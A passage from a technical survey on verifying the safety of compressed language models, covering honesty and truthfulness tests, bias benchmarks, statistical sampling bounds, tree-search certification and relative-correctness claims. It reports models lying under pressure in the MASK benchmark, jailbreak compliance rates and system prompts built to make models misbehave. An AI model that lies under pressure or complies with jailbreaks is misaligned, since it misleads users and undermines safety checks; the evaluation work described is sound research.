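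Toxicity scores can fall as a response continues, for example if it quotes an insult and then condemns it. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore count a response as toxic if a classifier gives the whole text, or any opening part of it, a score of at least 0.5. This makes every violation permanent but also makes the condition stricter, since the response that condemns the insult might now fail. For insecure code, they assume that later code never clears a pattern their rules have flagged.

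### Truthfulness and honesty

A response is truthful if it agrees with the facts, and honest if it agrees with what the model itself represents as true. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia:

| The model represents as true | The model's answer | Truthful | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" | Yes | Yes |
| Sydney | "Sydney" | No | Yes |
| Canberra | "Sydney" | No | No |
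| Sydney | "Canberra" | Yes | No |

The second and third rows contain the same answer, but it is honest in only one of them, so no oracle given only the response can tell them apart. An oracle for truthfulness, by contrast, needs only the response and the facts.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral prompts. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by requesting a misleading press statement. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Consistent neutral answers count as the model's belief. A judge model identifies the position in each response, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. In a check of 150 examples, the result matched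 hand labels 86.4 percent of the time.

With this method, GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent of the examples. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with the accuracy of a model's beliefs (0.87) but negatively with its honesty (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that many tests developers present as honesty tests measure knowledge instead.

An honesty test for a compressed copy has to measure the copy's own beliefs instead of reusing the original's. If compression loses the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" may be the copy's honest answer. Lost knowledge can also make a copy look more honest, because MASK does not count a false statement as a lie if the model has no consistent belief. Suppose the original lies on 40 of 100 prompts, and compression makes its beliefs inconsistent on 20 prompts, including eight of those 40. The lie rate then falls from 40 to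 32 percent, even if the copy makes the same statements under pressure. Comparing the models only on prompts where both have consistent beliefs avoids this. Evasive answers do not count as lies either, so honesty, like refusal, needs a second condition that the model answers the question.

Another approach is to look inside the model for information about which statements are true. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, trained simple classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal state at each layer, then tested them on topics left out of the training. In the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was close to 100 percent for both the original and a 4-bit build, even when the prompt told the model to lie. The 4-bit build had therefore kept this information.

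The prompts that told models to lie often produced false answers, but they did so in full-precision models as well as in 4-bit and 2-bit ones, so the experiment does not show that quantization makes models more deceptive. Also, a model that lies on request is following an instruction, and the person who gave the instruction is not misled.

### Truthfulness after quantization

Fu and colleagues also measured truthfulness directly. They asked models to judge simple statements, such as whether a city is in a certain country, and gave them TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

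| Build | Plain statements judged correctly | Negated statements judged correctly | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, truthful open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.2 | 93.2 | 38.6 | 60.1 |
| 4-bit AWQ | 95.1 | 91.8 | 36.5 | 59.6 |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 96.8 | 93.4 | 36.3 | 59.2 |
| 2-bit, first version | 85.1 | 92.0 | 31.9 | 59.7 |
| 2-bit, second version | 68.5 | 49.4 | 30.6 | 56.2 |

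The 4-bit builds lost little, while one 2-bit build did no better than guessing on negated statements. Bit width alone does not determine the damage. In Qwen2.5-14B, 4-bit AWQ lowered accuracy on pairs of statements joined by "and" from 92 to 74 percent, but a GPTQ build scored 93 percent.

With 817 questions, each TruthfulQA score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a 2-point drop in one model is weak evidence. But Fu and colleagues also tested two 4-bit builds of Llama-2-13B, *ACE-Compression* (2026) tested three of Qwen2.5-7B, and all seven 4-bit builds scored 0.5 to 2.7 points below their originals on the multiple-choice version. A build of Qwen2.5-7B with half its weights pruned scored 4.5 points lower than the original.

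The scoring method can determine whether a change appears. Abbas and colleagues found no significant change on TruthfulQA in any of 48 tests when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. When they listed the options by letter, 10 of 32 tests showed a significant change. The correct answer always came first in the list, and 4-bit quantization had changed all eight models' tendency to pick the first option, which probably explains most of the apparent changes in truthfulness.

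In open-ended answers, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so the test also scores how informative each answer is. At 4 bits, truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B fell by less than a point, but the share of informative answers fell from 27.5 to about 23.5 percent. DoLa, a decoding method that compares the predictions of different layers, raised the AWQ build's combined score for truth and informativeness from 13.9 to 17.5, above the original model's 16.5 with ordinary decoding. A certificate for a model under one decoding rule is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves under another.

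Truthfulness scores tend to fall along with general ability. *UniComp* compared 17 combinations of model and compression method and found a correlation of 0.73 between retained truthfulness and retained general performance. For safety, which included refusing misuse and resisting jailbreaks, the correlation with retained general performance was −0.04. These results fit Ren and colleagues' view that truthfulness tests largely measure knowledge. The results also mean that a good truthfulness score is no evidence that a compressed model still refuses misuse.

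Some false statements are easy to check, such as a reference to a software package that does not exist. According to *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), 4-bit quantization raised the rate of invented package names from 53.6 to 98.8 percent in a model with half a billion weights. At 8 bits, the increases were moderate. Invented names are a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious software under them.

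Larger models also lose facts under mild compression. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 8 to 9 billion weights and 11 compression methods. Even with 4-bit GPTQ or the removal of 5 percent of the layers, 22 to 35 percent of previously correct answers to factual questions became wrong. The compressed models often stayed fairly confident in the new answers, with a median confidence of about 0.4 to 0.6. Such answers may well be honest even though they are untruthful.

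### Properties that nobody listed

The main objection to certifying properties is that a list of properties covers only what its author thought of. Ferrara built the QuantiBias benchmark to test for such a gap. Builds of Qwen3.6-27B with 5.2 to 1.1 bits per weight all did about as well as the original on the usual checks. Their refusal and over-refusal rates hardly changed, and they chose the unbiased answer to about 97 percent of multiple-choice questions about social groups.

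Ferrara then gave the same builds open-ended requests, in eight languages, that left room for a stereotype but did not require one. An independent judge model labeled the answers, giving the stereotype rates of 24 to 27 percent described earlier. A certificate based on the usual three checks would have missed all of these stereotypes.

These figures do not show that compression caused the stereotypes. Ferrara did not run this test on the 16-bit original, which may have produced just as many. Ferrara also does not consider the rise from 24 to 27 percent established. The actual rate of stereotyped answers is uncertain too, because a second judge, from the same model family as the model under test, flagged only 4 to 8 percent of the answers.

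A separate benchmark in the same study gives better evidence that compression increased bias. When the builds continued biased text, the independent judge found bias in 13.5 percent of answers at 5.2 bits and 23.0 percent at 2.8 bits. With about 960 answers from each build, that difference is too large to be chance. The second judge found a larger difference.

Ferrara explains the pattern by how close each decision is to being reversed. Suppose a model avoids a stereotype by a margin m, and rounding adds random noise of typical size σ to that margin. If m is six times σ, the noise reverses the decision about once in a billion cases. Removing one bit doubles σ, which raises the chance to 0.13 percent. If m equals σ, the chance is already 16 percent, and removing one bit raises it to 31 percent. Safety training rewards refusal directly and may give it a wide margin, while few developers train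 models to avoid stereotypes in open-ended writing. Ferrara presents this as an account that fits the data, not as a proof.

An overall score can also hide changes in a listed property. Wu and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B preferred stereotypical readings of sentences about men and women. After 3-bit quantization with a method called OmniQuant, this preference rose by about 6 points for men and fell by about 4 for women, so the overall score hardly changed. In a pruned build, the preference fell by 53 points in sentences about secretaries but by only 2 points overall. The secretary result is the most extreme of many subgroups, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −78 to −14 points. The earlier *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) found that compression can reduce one type of harm, such as toxic text, while making unfair portrayals of social groups worse.

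One reply to the objection is that full equivalence would cover unlisted properties but is rarely attainable at the bit widths people use. Kaya's 8-bit builds fell short of it, and *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports differences on individual questions even between models with similar accuracy. A looser limit on the distance between outputs still allows large changes in rare behavior, and even a perfect copy would keep any stereotypes the original produces.

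The other reply is that developers can add properties to their lists. Now that QuantiBias exists, a developer can add a limit on stereotypes in open-ended answers, and the results of Wu and colleagues are a reason to set separate limits for different groups. But testing small groups takes many more prompts, and a longer list gives a bad copy more chances to pass some test by luck. With 20 tests, each with a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing a copy that fails the property, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 64 percent if the tests are independent. To keep the total risk below 5 percent, the developer could limit each test's risk to 0.25 percent.

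A longer list of properties still covers only problems that somebody has found. Output distances can help find others, even when they are too large to certify anything. A developer can compare the original model and the compressed copy on a wide range of prompts, read the responses where they differ most, and add a property for any harmful change they find.

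## Absolute guarantees on the compressed model itself

A tester can check a compressed model against a specification without running the original. This gives an absolute guarantee, which is a limit on how often the oracle rejects the compressed model's responses. The tester can sample responses and count the failures, search the response distribution systematically, or prove that every set of weights in some region meets the specification. All three methods rely on the oracle to judge responses correctly.

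### Counting failures in a sample

Suppose the copy must fail less than 0.1 percent of the time. A tester draws 3,000 independent responses, and the oracle accepts all of them. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent, the probability of this result would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497

and it would be lower still if the rate were higher. A copy that breaks the limit therefore passes less than 5 percent of the time, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. The smallest number of trials that supports this claim is 2,995. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of

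1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 trials the limit is about 1 percent, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million trials.

If some responses fail, the upper limit is the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of seeing that few failures. Statisticians call this exact method the Clopper–Pearson interval. Supporting a claim of "below 0.1 percent" takes about 4,740 trials with one failure and about 6,290 with two. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which also gives a lower limit and splits the 5 percent risk between the two limits. This version takes 3,688 trials without a failure to support an upper limit of 0.1 percent.

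The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose someone plans 2,995 trials but, after seeing one failure, extends the test to 4,742 and passes the copy if there are no more failures. Under this rule, a copy with a failure rate of exactly 0.1 percent would pass about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

A small test also rejects many good copies. A copy that fails 0.05 percent of the time fails half as often as the limit allows, but it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A developer who expects a few failures should plan a larger test that allows for them.

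### What the sample says about prompts

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and come from the distribution the claim describes. If the tester samples 3,000 responses to one prompt, the result applies only to that prompt. If the tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a stated source and samples one response to each, the result applies to the average failure rate over that source. This result does not bound the failure rate on any particular prompt, including those an attacker would choose. A hand-compiled benchmark is not a random sample of what users ask, so a bound based on it applies only to prompts chosen in the same way.

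Ten responses to each of 300 prompts provide weaker evidence than one response to each of 3,000 prompts. Suppose the copy always fails on 1 percent of prompts and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 1 percent, ten times the limit, but a random set of 300 prompts has a 4.9 percent chance of including none of the bad ones, in which case all 3,000 responses would be acceptable. With greedy decoding, the nine extra responses to each prompt would add no information because they would be identical to the first.

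Testing a limit for every prompt takes many more responses than testing a limit on the average. The nerve-agent specification had 200 prompts, each with a limit of 0.1 percent. Testing them one by one would take about 600,000 responses, or about 1.7 million for 95 percent confidence that all 200 results were right.

### Searching the response distribution

Sampling uses only the text the model produces, but anyone with a compressed copy can also read its next-token probabilities. BEAVER, the method of Wadhwa and colleagues, uses these probabilities to calculate limits that hold with certainty instead of with 95 percent confidence.

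BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses to one prompt. The tree starts from the empty response, and each step along a branch adds a token. A branch's probability is the product of its token probabilities. The ends of the branches form the frontier, which consists of complete responses the oracle has accepted, complete responses it has rejected, and everything still unresolved.

At each step, BEAVER picks the most probable unresolved branch. If the response is incomplete, the model runs once to give the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which become new branches. If it is complete, the oracle judges it. The limits on the probability of an acceptable response are

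lower limit = total probability of accepted responses

upper limit = 1 − total probability of rejected responses

The upper limit counts every unresolved branch as acceptable, and the lower limit counts none of them. The lower limit starts at 0 and the upper limit at 1, and they can only move closer together, so the tester can stop at any time and still have a valid result.

Here is a small example for the nerve-agent request, in which each token is a whole phrase:

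| Step | Branch selected | Probability | What happens | Limits afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty response | 1.00 | Splits into "No." (0.70), "Sorry." (0.23), "The first step is …" (0.06) and rarer openings (0.01) | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "No." | 0.70 | Ends there (0.68) or continues (0.02) | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | "No.", ended | 0.68 | Oracle accepts | 0.68 to 1 |
| 4 | "Sorry." | 0.23 | Ends there (0.22) or continues (0.01) | 0.68 to 1 |
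| 5 | "Sorry.", ended | 0.22 | Oracle accepts | 0.90 to 1 |
| 6 | "The first step is …" | 0.06 | Ends there (0.05) or continues (0.01) | 0.90 to 1 |
| 7 | "The first step is …", ended | 0.05 | Oracle rejects | 0.90 to 0.95 |

After four runs of the compressed model, accepted responses have a total probability of 90 percent, rejected responses 5 percent and unresolved branches 5 percent. The probability of a safe response is therefore between 90 and 95 percent. This proves that the model meets a requirement of at least 90 percent and fails one of at least 99.9 percent. The search would have to resolve more branches to determine whether the model meets a requirement of at least 93 percent.

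The search normally stops when no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always expanding the most probable branch first reaches any tolerance in the fewest possible runs of the model. A branch can never be more probable than the one it grew from, so every method has to expand all incomplete branches above the tolerance, and this rule expands no others. But the total probability of the unresolved branches can still be much larger than the tolerance. In one of their toy examples, each unresolved branch had a probability of at most 0.08, but the total was 0.33.

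### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five standard open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights, not compressed copies, on three tasks. In addition to the test for leaked email addresses, the models completed C and C++ code at points where the original programmer had written an insecure line, and finished sentences that invited toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, and each prompt included a system prompt designed to make the model misbehave. The table shows how many of the 300 BEAVER proved safe, proved risky or left open, where "safe" means that the probability of an acceptable response is at least 90 percent:

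| Model | Email addresses: safe / risky / open | Code: safe / risky / open | Toxic text: safe / risky / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 147 / 153 / 0 | 54 / 103 / 143 | 142 / 54 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 151 / 145 / 4 | 59 / 117 / 124 | 1 / 281 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86 / 162 / 52 | 19 / 120 / 161 | 0 / 262 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 124 / 157 / 19 | 57 / 97 / 146 | 74 / 93 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 133 / 151 / 16 | 25 / 155 / 120 | 1 / 279 / 20 |

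The search left 6 percent of the email prompts and 46 percent of the code prompts undecided. An email address is short, and the model usually has only a few plausible candidates, so 15 to 26 runs of the model per prompt were enough. Each code prompt took more than 1,100 runs on average, or about two minutes.

The prompts are a random sample from a larger set, so these results also limit how many prompts in that set could be risky or safe. For Qwen3-4B and toxic text, BEAVER proved 54 of 300 prompts risky, so with 95 percent confidence at least 14 percent of all such prompts are risky. A safety certificate needs an upper limit, which has to count the 104 open prompts as possible failures. Including them brings the total to 158 of 300, which gives an upper limit of about 58 percent.

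On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method given the same number of model runs. That method added up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it drew, rather than using the binomial test, so drawing a response again gained nothing. The same 2,500 runs could also generate 78 responses of 32 tokens for a binomial test. If 23 of those were acceptable, the test would put the probability of an acceptable response below about 40 percent, far short of the required 90. Sampling can therefore identify many risky prompts with little computation if the tester accepts a small chance of error.

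### Why long responses stay unresolved

A model can refuse in a huge number of ways, and each wording may be very unlikely. Suppose a model always refuses in 20 tokens but chooses between two equally likely words at each position. It then has 2²⁰, or about a million, equally likely refusals. With a tolerance of 0.001, the search runs the model 1,023 times and stops after ten tokens, with 1,024 incomplete branches. It has found no complete response, so the limits are still 0 and 1 even though the model never fails.

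Wadhwa and colleagues found something similar when they tested two reasoning models. They ran BEAVER on answers that followed reasoning which had concluded that the model should refuse. It proved the answer safe in 45 of 103 cases for one model and in only 1 of 301 for the other. It could not decide most of the rest because the refusals had too many possible wordings.

Further searching narrows the gap between the limits slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced the average gap from 0.247 to 0.153 but took more than five times as many runs. If that trend continued, shrinking the gap to 0.001 would take more than 100 billion runs per prompt. Sampling 3,000 responses of 32 tokens takes at most 96,000 runs and can show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. For long responses and strict limits, sampling is far more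 practical.

Restricting the decoding rule makes the search much easier. When the test sampled only from Qwen3-4B's most probable tokens at a temperature of 0.7, the number of open code prompts fell from 144 to 9. With greedy decoding there were none, because each prompt has only one response. But a user who downloads the copy can change the decoding rule.

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but look only for harmful responses. They generate examples of harmful and harmless responses, find the direction in the model's internal state that separates them, and follow branches that point toward harm and are not too unlikely. The total probability of the harmful responses they find is a proven lower limit on the failure rate, even if the direction predicts harm poorly.

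In one test, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. Sampling 1,000 tokens produced no harmful response and put the failure rate between 0 and 5.2 percent. With the same number of tokens, the search proved the rate was at least one in 2.4 million. A lower bound like this can show that a compressed model breaks a requirement, but not that it meets one.

### Recompressing a tested copy

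If the developer recompresses the model with a different method or bit width, the earlier sample no longer supports any guarantee about the new copy. The simplest solution is to draw another 3,000 responses from that copy.

A tester can reuse part of the original model's result by establishing an upper limit on how often the original and compressed models' verdicts differ. The compressed model's failure rate is then at most the limit already established for the original plus this limit on disagreement. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to image classifiers. Its certificates set a minimum for how often a network correctly recognizes an image with random noise added. On one network, reusing the original's results cut the time to certify an 8-bit copy from 2.91 to 0.71 hours.

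The method saves samples when the original and compressed classifiers rarely disagree, because estimating a probability near 0 takes far fewer samples than estimating one near one half. The original and 8-bit classifiers disagreed on less than 1 percent of noisy images. If the original classifier is already right almost every time, estimating the disagreement saves nothing, so the method tests the compressed classifier directly.

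The same applies to a safety certificate with a low failure rate. Suppose the old copy has a limit of 0.1 percent, and 3,000 comparisons with the new copy show no disagreement. The combined limit is 0.2 percent with 90 percent confidence. By comparison, 3,000 acceptable responses from the new copy alone would give a limit of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. In practice, the copies would disagree on some prompts. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the verdict on at least 3 percent of prompts, far too many to support a limit of 0.1 percent.

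A BEAVER tree is partly reusable too. The oracle's verdicts depend only on the text, so they still hold for the responses in the tree, and the tester needs only the new copy's probabilities for the same branches. In the small example, the new copy might give the accepted responses a total probability of 0.84 and the rejected one 0.08. The new lower and upper limits would be 0.84 and 0.92, so the tester couldn't tell whether the copy meets the 90 percent requirement until the search resolves more branches. The more probability the new copy gives to wordings in unresolved branches, the longer the search has to continue.

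Even on an unchanged model, small numerical differences between repeated BEAVER runs changed the classification of 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts.

### Certifying a region of weights

Testing every new copy would be unnecessary if a proof covered all the copies in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed such a proof for models that developers continue to train. They call the set of weights that it covers a locally invariant domain. This is a connected region T that contains the model's current weights θ and in which every set of weights θ′ satisfies

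average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and the average is over the distribution of inputs. The score φ could be 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 for an acceptable one, in which case δ is the highest failure rate allowed.

The simplest region is a box that gives each weight its own interval. Suppose a filter has two weights, w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = −0.5, and blocks a request if its score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is positive. For a harmful request with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the score is 0.5. If w₁ can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and w₂ anywhere between −0.6 and −0.4, the score lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so every filter in the box blocks the request.

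If quantization rounds the weights to 1.07 and −0.53, the compressed filter is in the box, so the guarantee covers it without a test. If the second weight becomes −0.67 instead, the filter is outside the box. It is still safe because its score is 0.40, even though the guarantee no longer applies.

For a network with several layers, the method carries the intervals from layer to layer and calculates the worst possible average score in the box. An optimizer then enlarges the box as far as it can while keeping this worst case within δ. To keep a model in the box during further training, the method moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest edge.

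Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not test compression, but their guarantee does not depend on how the new weights were produced. A developer who recompresses a model would only have to check that each weight is in its interval, without running the model. The same intervals could cover any number of copies. Pruned copies could also qualify if the interval for each removed weight includes zero.

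Getting a quantized copy into the box is the difficult part. Moving a weight to the edge of its interval does not work, because the edge is rarely one of the sixteen values that a 4-bit format allows. If those values are evenly spaced from −0.8 to 1.2, they are 0.133 apart, and ordinary rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067. Either the box would need to extend that far on both sides of every weight, or the quantizer would have to choose an allowed value inside each interval. The guarantee is lost if even one weight falls outside its interval. The box also covers only the weights, not errors from quantizing the cache or other intermediate values.

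The proof still needs a sample of inputs, since nobody can calculate an average over all possible inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a general inequality that adds a margin for sampling error. With 3,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 2.2 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.5 million examples. The binomial test would need only about 3,000 examples to reach the same 0.1-point margin if the tester fixed the box first and then found that all the weights in it gave an acceptable answer on every new example.

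So far the method works only on a small scale. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified whole networks only for recognizing handwritten digits, and those networks had two small convolutional layers and a final dense layer. For a larger image classifier, they allowed only the final layer to change. They also trained classifiers for hate speech and sentiment on the outputs of large language models, but the language models stayed fixed and the certified region covered one linear layer. In these tests they certified accuracy on an earlier task, not refusal.

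Depth is the main obstacle, because the intervals widen at each layer until the worst case is too pessimistic to be useful. The optimizer therefore allows almost no change in the early layers. This is often acceptable for further training, which can concentrate on the last layers, but quantization usually changes weights throughout the model. For a language model, the proof would also have to bound how weight changes in a transformer's attention layers affect its outputs.

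In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) extended the method to agents that learn by trial and error. Every agent in the certified region avoids the forbidden actions in all the hazardous situations the developer listed. They tested it in small grid worlds, where an agent has to avoid hazards such as holes in the ice. A developer can feasibly list every hazardous situation in these worlds, but not everything a user might ask a chatbot.

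### Reusing a proof from copy to copy

Another option is to prove the property separately for each copy but reuse part of the work. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) did this for image classifiers. The property was that the classifier gives an image the same label after any alteration of a given kind, such as an attacker changing a small patch.

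The method starts by finding a template, a range of values for each neuron at a middle layer of the original network from which the remaining layers always produce the correct label. For each compressed copy, it adjusts the template slightly and checks that the copy's remaining layers also produce the correct label from it. The verifier then follows each set of altered images through the copy to the middle layer. If every neuron's values lie within the template, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the verifier continues to the last layer as usual. For example, if the template for one neuron runs from 0.5 to 3.5, values between 1.6 and 2.7 are within it.

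Proof transfer saves time because one template can serve many checks. A digit image has 729 possible positions for a patch of two by two pixels, and each position needs its own proof. For networks quantized to 16 or 8 bits, proof transfer was typically 1.55 times as fast as starting from scratch, and at best 4.1 times as fast. For pruned networks, it was typically 1.48 times as fast.

A proof that covers a region of weights applies to any copy inside it without a new proof, but not to copies outside it. Proof transfer requires a new check for every copy, but it can work wherever the weights end up, provided the values at the middle layer stay close to the original's. If they don't, the time spent looking for a match is wasted. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found that careless reuse of templates can make verification slower than using none. With a simple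 verifier on one digit-recognition network, the existing strategy matched only 29 percent of the checks and saved almost no time. A strategy tuned to the network matched 92 percent and was 1.4 times as fast as verification without templates.

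## What "no worse than the original" means

A developer who cannot show that a compressed model meets a fixed limit can still ask whether compression made it worse. Software engineers faced a similar choice when checking new versions of programs, and they defined "no worse" exactly.

### Comparing two versions of a program

An assertion is a condition that programmers write into their code and that has to hold whenever the program reaches that line, for example that an address in memory is valid. A verification tool normally tries to prove that no input can make any assertion fail. In *Differential Assertion Checking*, Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013) asked only whether there is an input on which the old version of a program passes and the new version fails.

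| Old version | New version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Acceptable |
| Passes | Fails | Differential error |
| Fails | Passes | Acceptable, a bug fix |
| Fails | Fails | Acceptable, an old bug |

If no input causes a differential error, the new version is "relatively correct".

One of their examples is a short function that copies text from one area of memory to another. The old version reads the next character before checking whether there is room for it, and the new version checks first. To prove that the new version never touches invalid memory, an engineer would have to describe the sizes of both areas, state that they do not overlap, and work out what stays true each time the loop repeats. The relative proof needs no such description of the memory and only has to show that the new version touches only locations that the old one also touches. The reverse claim is false,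 and the tool finds a counterexample. When the size is zero, the old version reads a character and the new one does not.

Lahiri and colleagues considered equivalence too strong a requirement for most purposes, because most software changes alter some behavior, often deliberately. They considered full correctness too laborious to check, because a tool that lacks a program's unwritten assumptions reports many faults that can never occur. They checked 89 versions of six small programs for null pointers, which are addresses that do not refer to any data. Checking the new versions without comparing them to older ones produced warnings in 72. Comparing each procedure with its older counterpart reduced this to 35, and comparing whole programs reduced it to 10. However, the whole-program comparison ran out of memory on a seventh, larger program.

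Equivalence is an extreme case of relative correctness. If the assertion could be any condition on the outputs, the new version must give the same outputs as the old one to be sure of passing whenever the old one does. Likewise, a compressed model must have the same response distribution as the original to be no worse on every possible property.

A year later, *Verification Modulo Versions*, by Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, described a tool that works out and stores the conditions the old version relied on in its surroundings, such as "this outside function returns a positive number", and assumes them when it checks the new version. A sufficient condition guarantees that the old version works, so a new version that can fail under it has introduced a fault. For example, if the old program needs a positive number y from an outside function and the new one subtracts 2 from y first, the old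 program works when y is 1 but the new one fails. A necessary condition holds whenever the old version works, so a new version that cannot fail under it is relatively correct. Using necessary conditions reduced the warnings in three open-source projects from 826 to 226.

Logozzo and colleagues argue that developers care most about new faults. Developers trust the old code because people have tested, reviewed and used it, and they sometimes leave a known bug alone to avoid compatibility problems. The same argument supports comparing a compressed model with its original, provided someone has tested the original properly.

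### Three strengths of the claim

For a language model, the oracle's verdict on a response replaces the assertion. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one response, so the definition applies directly. The copy has a differential error on any prompt where the original's response passes and the copy's response fails.

With random sampling, the definition stops being useful. Almost any prompt could produce an acceptable response in one run and an unacceptable one in the next, so even the original would have differential errors when compared with itself. Lahiri and colleagues avoid this problem in programs by giving both versions the same sequence of random choices. For language models, it is simpler to compare probabilities. Let f(p) and g(p) be the probabilities that the original and the copy give an unacceptable response to prompt p, and let F and G be their averages over all the prompts.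 "No worse" can then mean three things:

| Claim | Example |
|---|---|
| No prompt gets worse | g(p) ≤ f(p) for every prompt |
| The overall rate rises by at most a margin | G ≤ F + 0.05 |
| The overall rate rises by at most a factor | G ≤ 2F |

A copy that meets the condition for every prompt also meets the margin and factor conditions on the same prompts, but the reverse is not true. In Kaya's jailbreak test, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B satisfies any margin or factor because it complied less often than the original, but it newly complied with 13 of the 400 prompts. When Kaya supplied a compliant opening on 562 other prompts, the compliance rate did not change, but 104 verdicts did, so the copy did worse on 52 prompts.

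A ban on any new failure would rule out even very mild compression. Kaya's figures imply that the three 8-bit builds newly failed on 29, 25 and 5 of the 562 prompts. Some of these failures may not reflect a higher probability of harm, because a tiny change can determine whether a greedily decoded reply passes or fails. A developer could instead apply the strict rule to a short list of the most dangerous requests, such as the one for a nerve agent, and allow a set margin of new failures on the rest.

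An average over several models can also hide changes in individual models, as it did for refusals of safe requests in the eight small models that Abbas and colleagues tested. A compression method that is no worse on average may therefore still make a particular model worse.

### Margins and factors

A margin and a factor can give opposite answers. This table compares a margin of one percentage point with a factor of two:

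| Original's failure rate | Copy's failure rate | Within one point? | At most double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | Yes | No |
| 1% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 15% | No | Yes |

The two limits are equal when the original fails 1 percent of the time. The factor is stricter below that rate, and the margin is stricter above it. If the original never fails, the factor allows the copy no failures, and no finite sample can establish that the copy never fails.

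The copy in the top row would also pass a fixed ceiling of 1 percent, although it fails five times as often as the original. On a service that receives a million harmful requests a day, compression would cause 4,000 more harmful replies daily. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the replies are.

A rule that uses a factor also has to specify which rate the factor applies to. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports refusal rates for five models given harmful medical requests. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3 to 30.7 percent, a loss of nearly 18 percent of its refusals. But the share of requests it did not refuse rose from 62.7 to 69.3 percent, a factor of only 1.1. This copy would fail a rule that it must keep 90 percent of the original's refusals, but pass a rule that failures to refuse may grow by at most 20 percent.

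### Why compare with the original

A relative guarantee uses the original model's rate of complying with harmful requests as the threshold, so people don't have to agree on an acceptable absolute rate. Someone still has to choose the margin or factor.

Comparing the compressed model with the original also removes some effects of the test itself, because a harder set of prompts or a longer reply limit tends to change both models' rates. When Kaya tripled the reply limit for some of the jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Llama model's compliance was 10.7 points below the original's with either limit.

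The prompts still matter, and they affect margins and factors differently. If the original complies with 2 of 80 prompts and the copy with 4, the difference is 2.5 percentage points and the ratio is 2.

| Prompts added to the 80 | Original | Copy | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 80 | 4 of 80 | 2.5 points | 2.0 |
| 20 on which both models always comply | 22 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 2.0 points | 1.09 |
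| 920 on which both models always refuse | 2 of 1,000 | 4 of 1,000 | 0.2 points | 2.0 |

A factor is easier to meet on very hard prompts, and a margin is easier to meet on very easy ones. The tester therefore has to choose the prompts before seeing the results, and a user should ask which prompts were used.

Testing each model separately and subtracting the results often fails to settle a relative claim. Suppose a search of the response distribution shows that the original's probability of an acceptable response to some prompt is between 0.90 and 0.95, and the copy's is between 0.86 and 0.93. The change could be anything between

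0.86 − 0.95 = −0.09 and 0.93 − 0.90 = +0.03

The copy could be anywhere from nine points worse to three points better, so these results neither confirm nor rule out that it is at most five points worse. This range is 12 points wide because it adds the widths of the two intervals. Verifying two small networks separately caused the same problem because it ignored that both receive the same input. For language models, testers can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving both models the same prompts and examining the verdicts that changed.

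### Weak originals and repeated steps

A guarantee relative to the original model allows a compressed copy to be unsafe if the original was. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45 percent of Kaya's jailbreak prompts before compression. A margin of five percentage points would allow a copy to comply with 50 percent, and a limit of twice the original rate would allow 90 percent.

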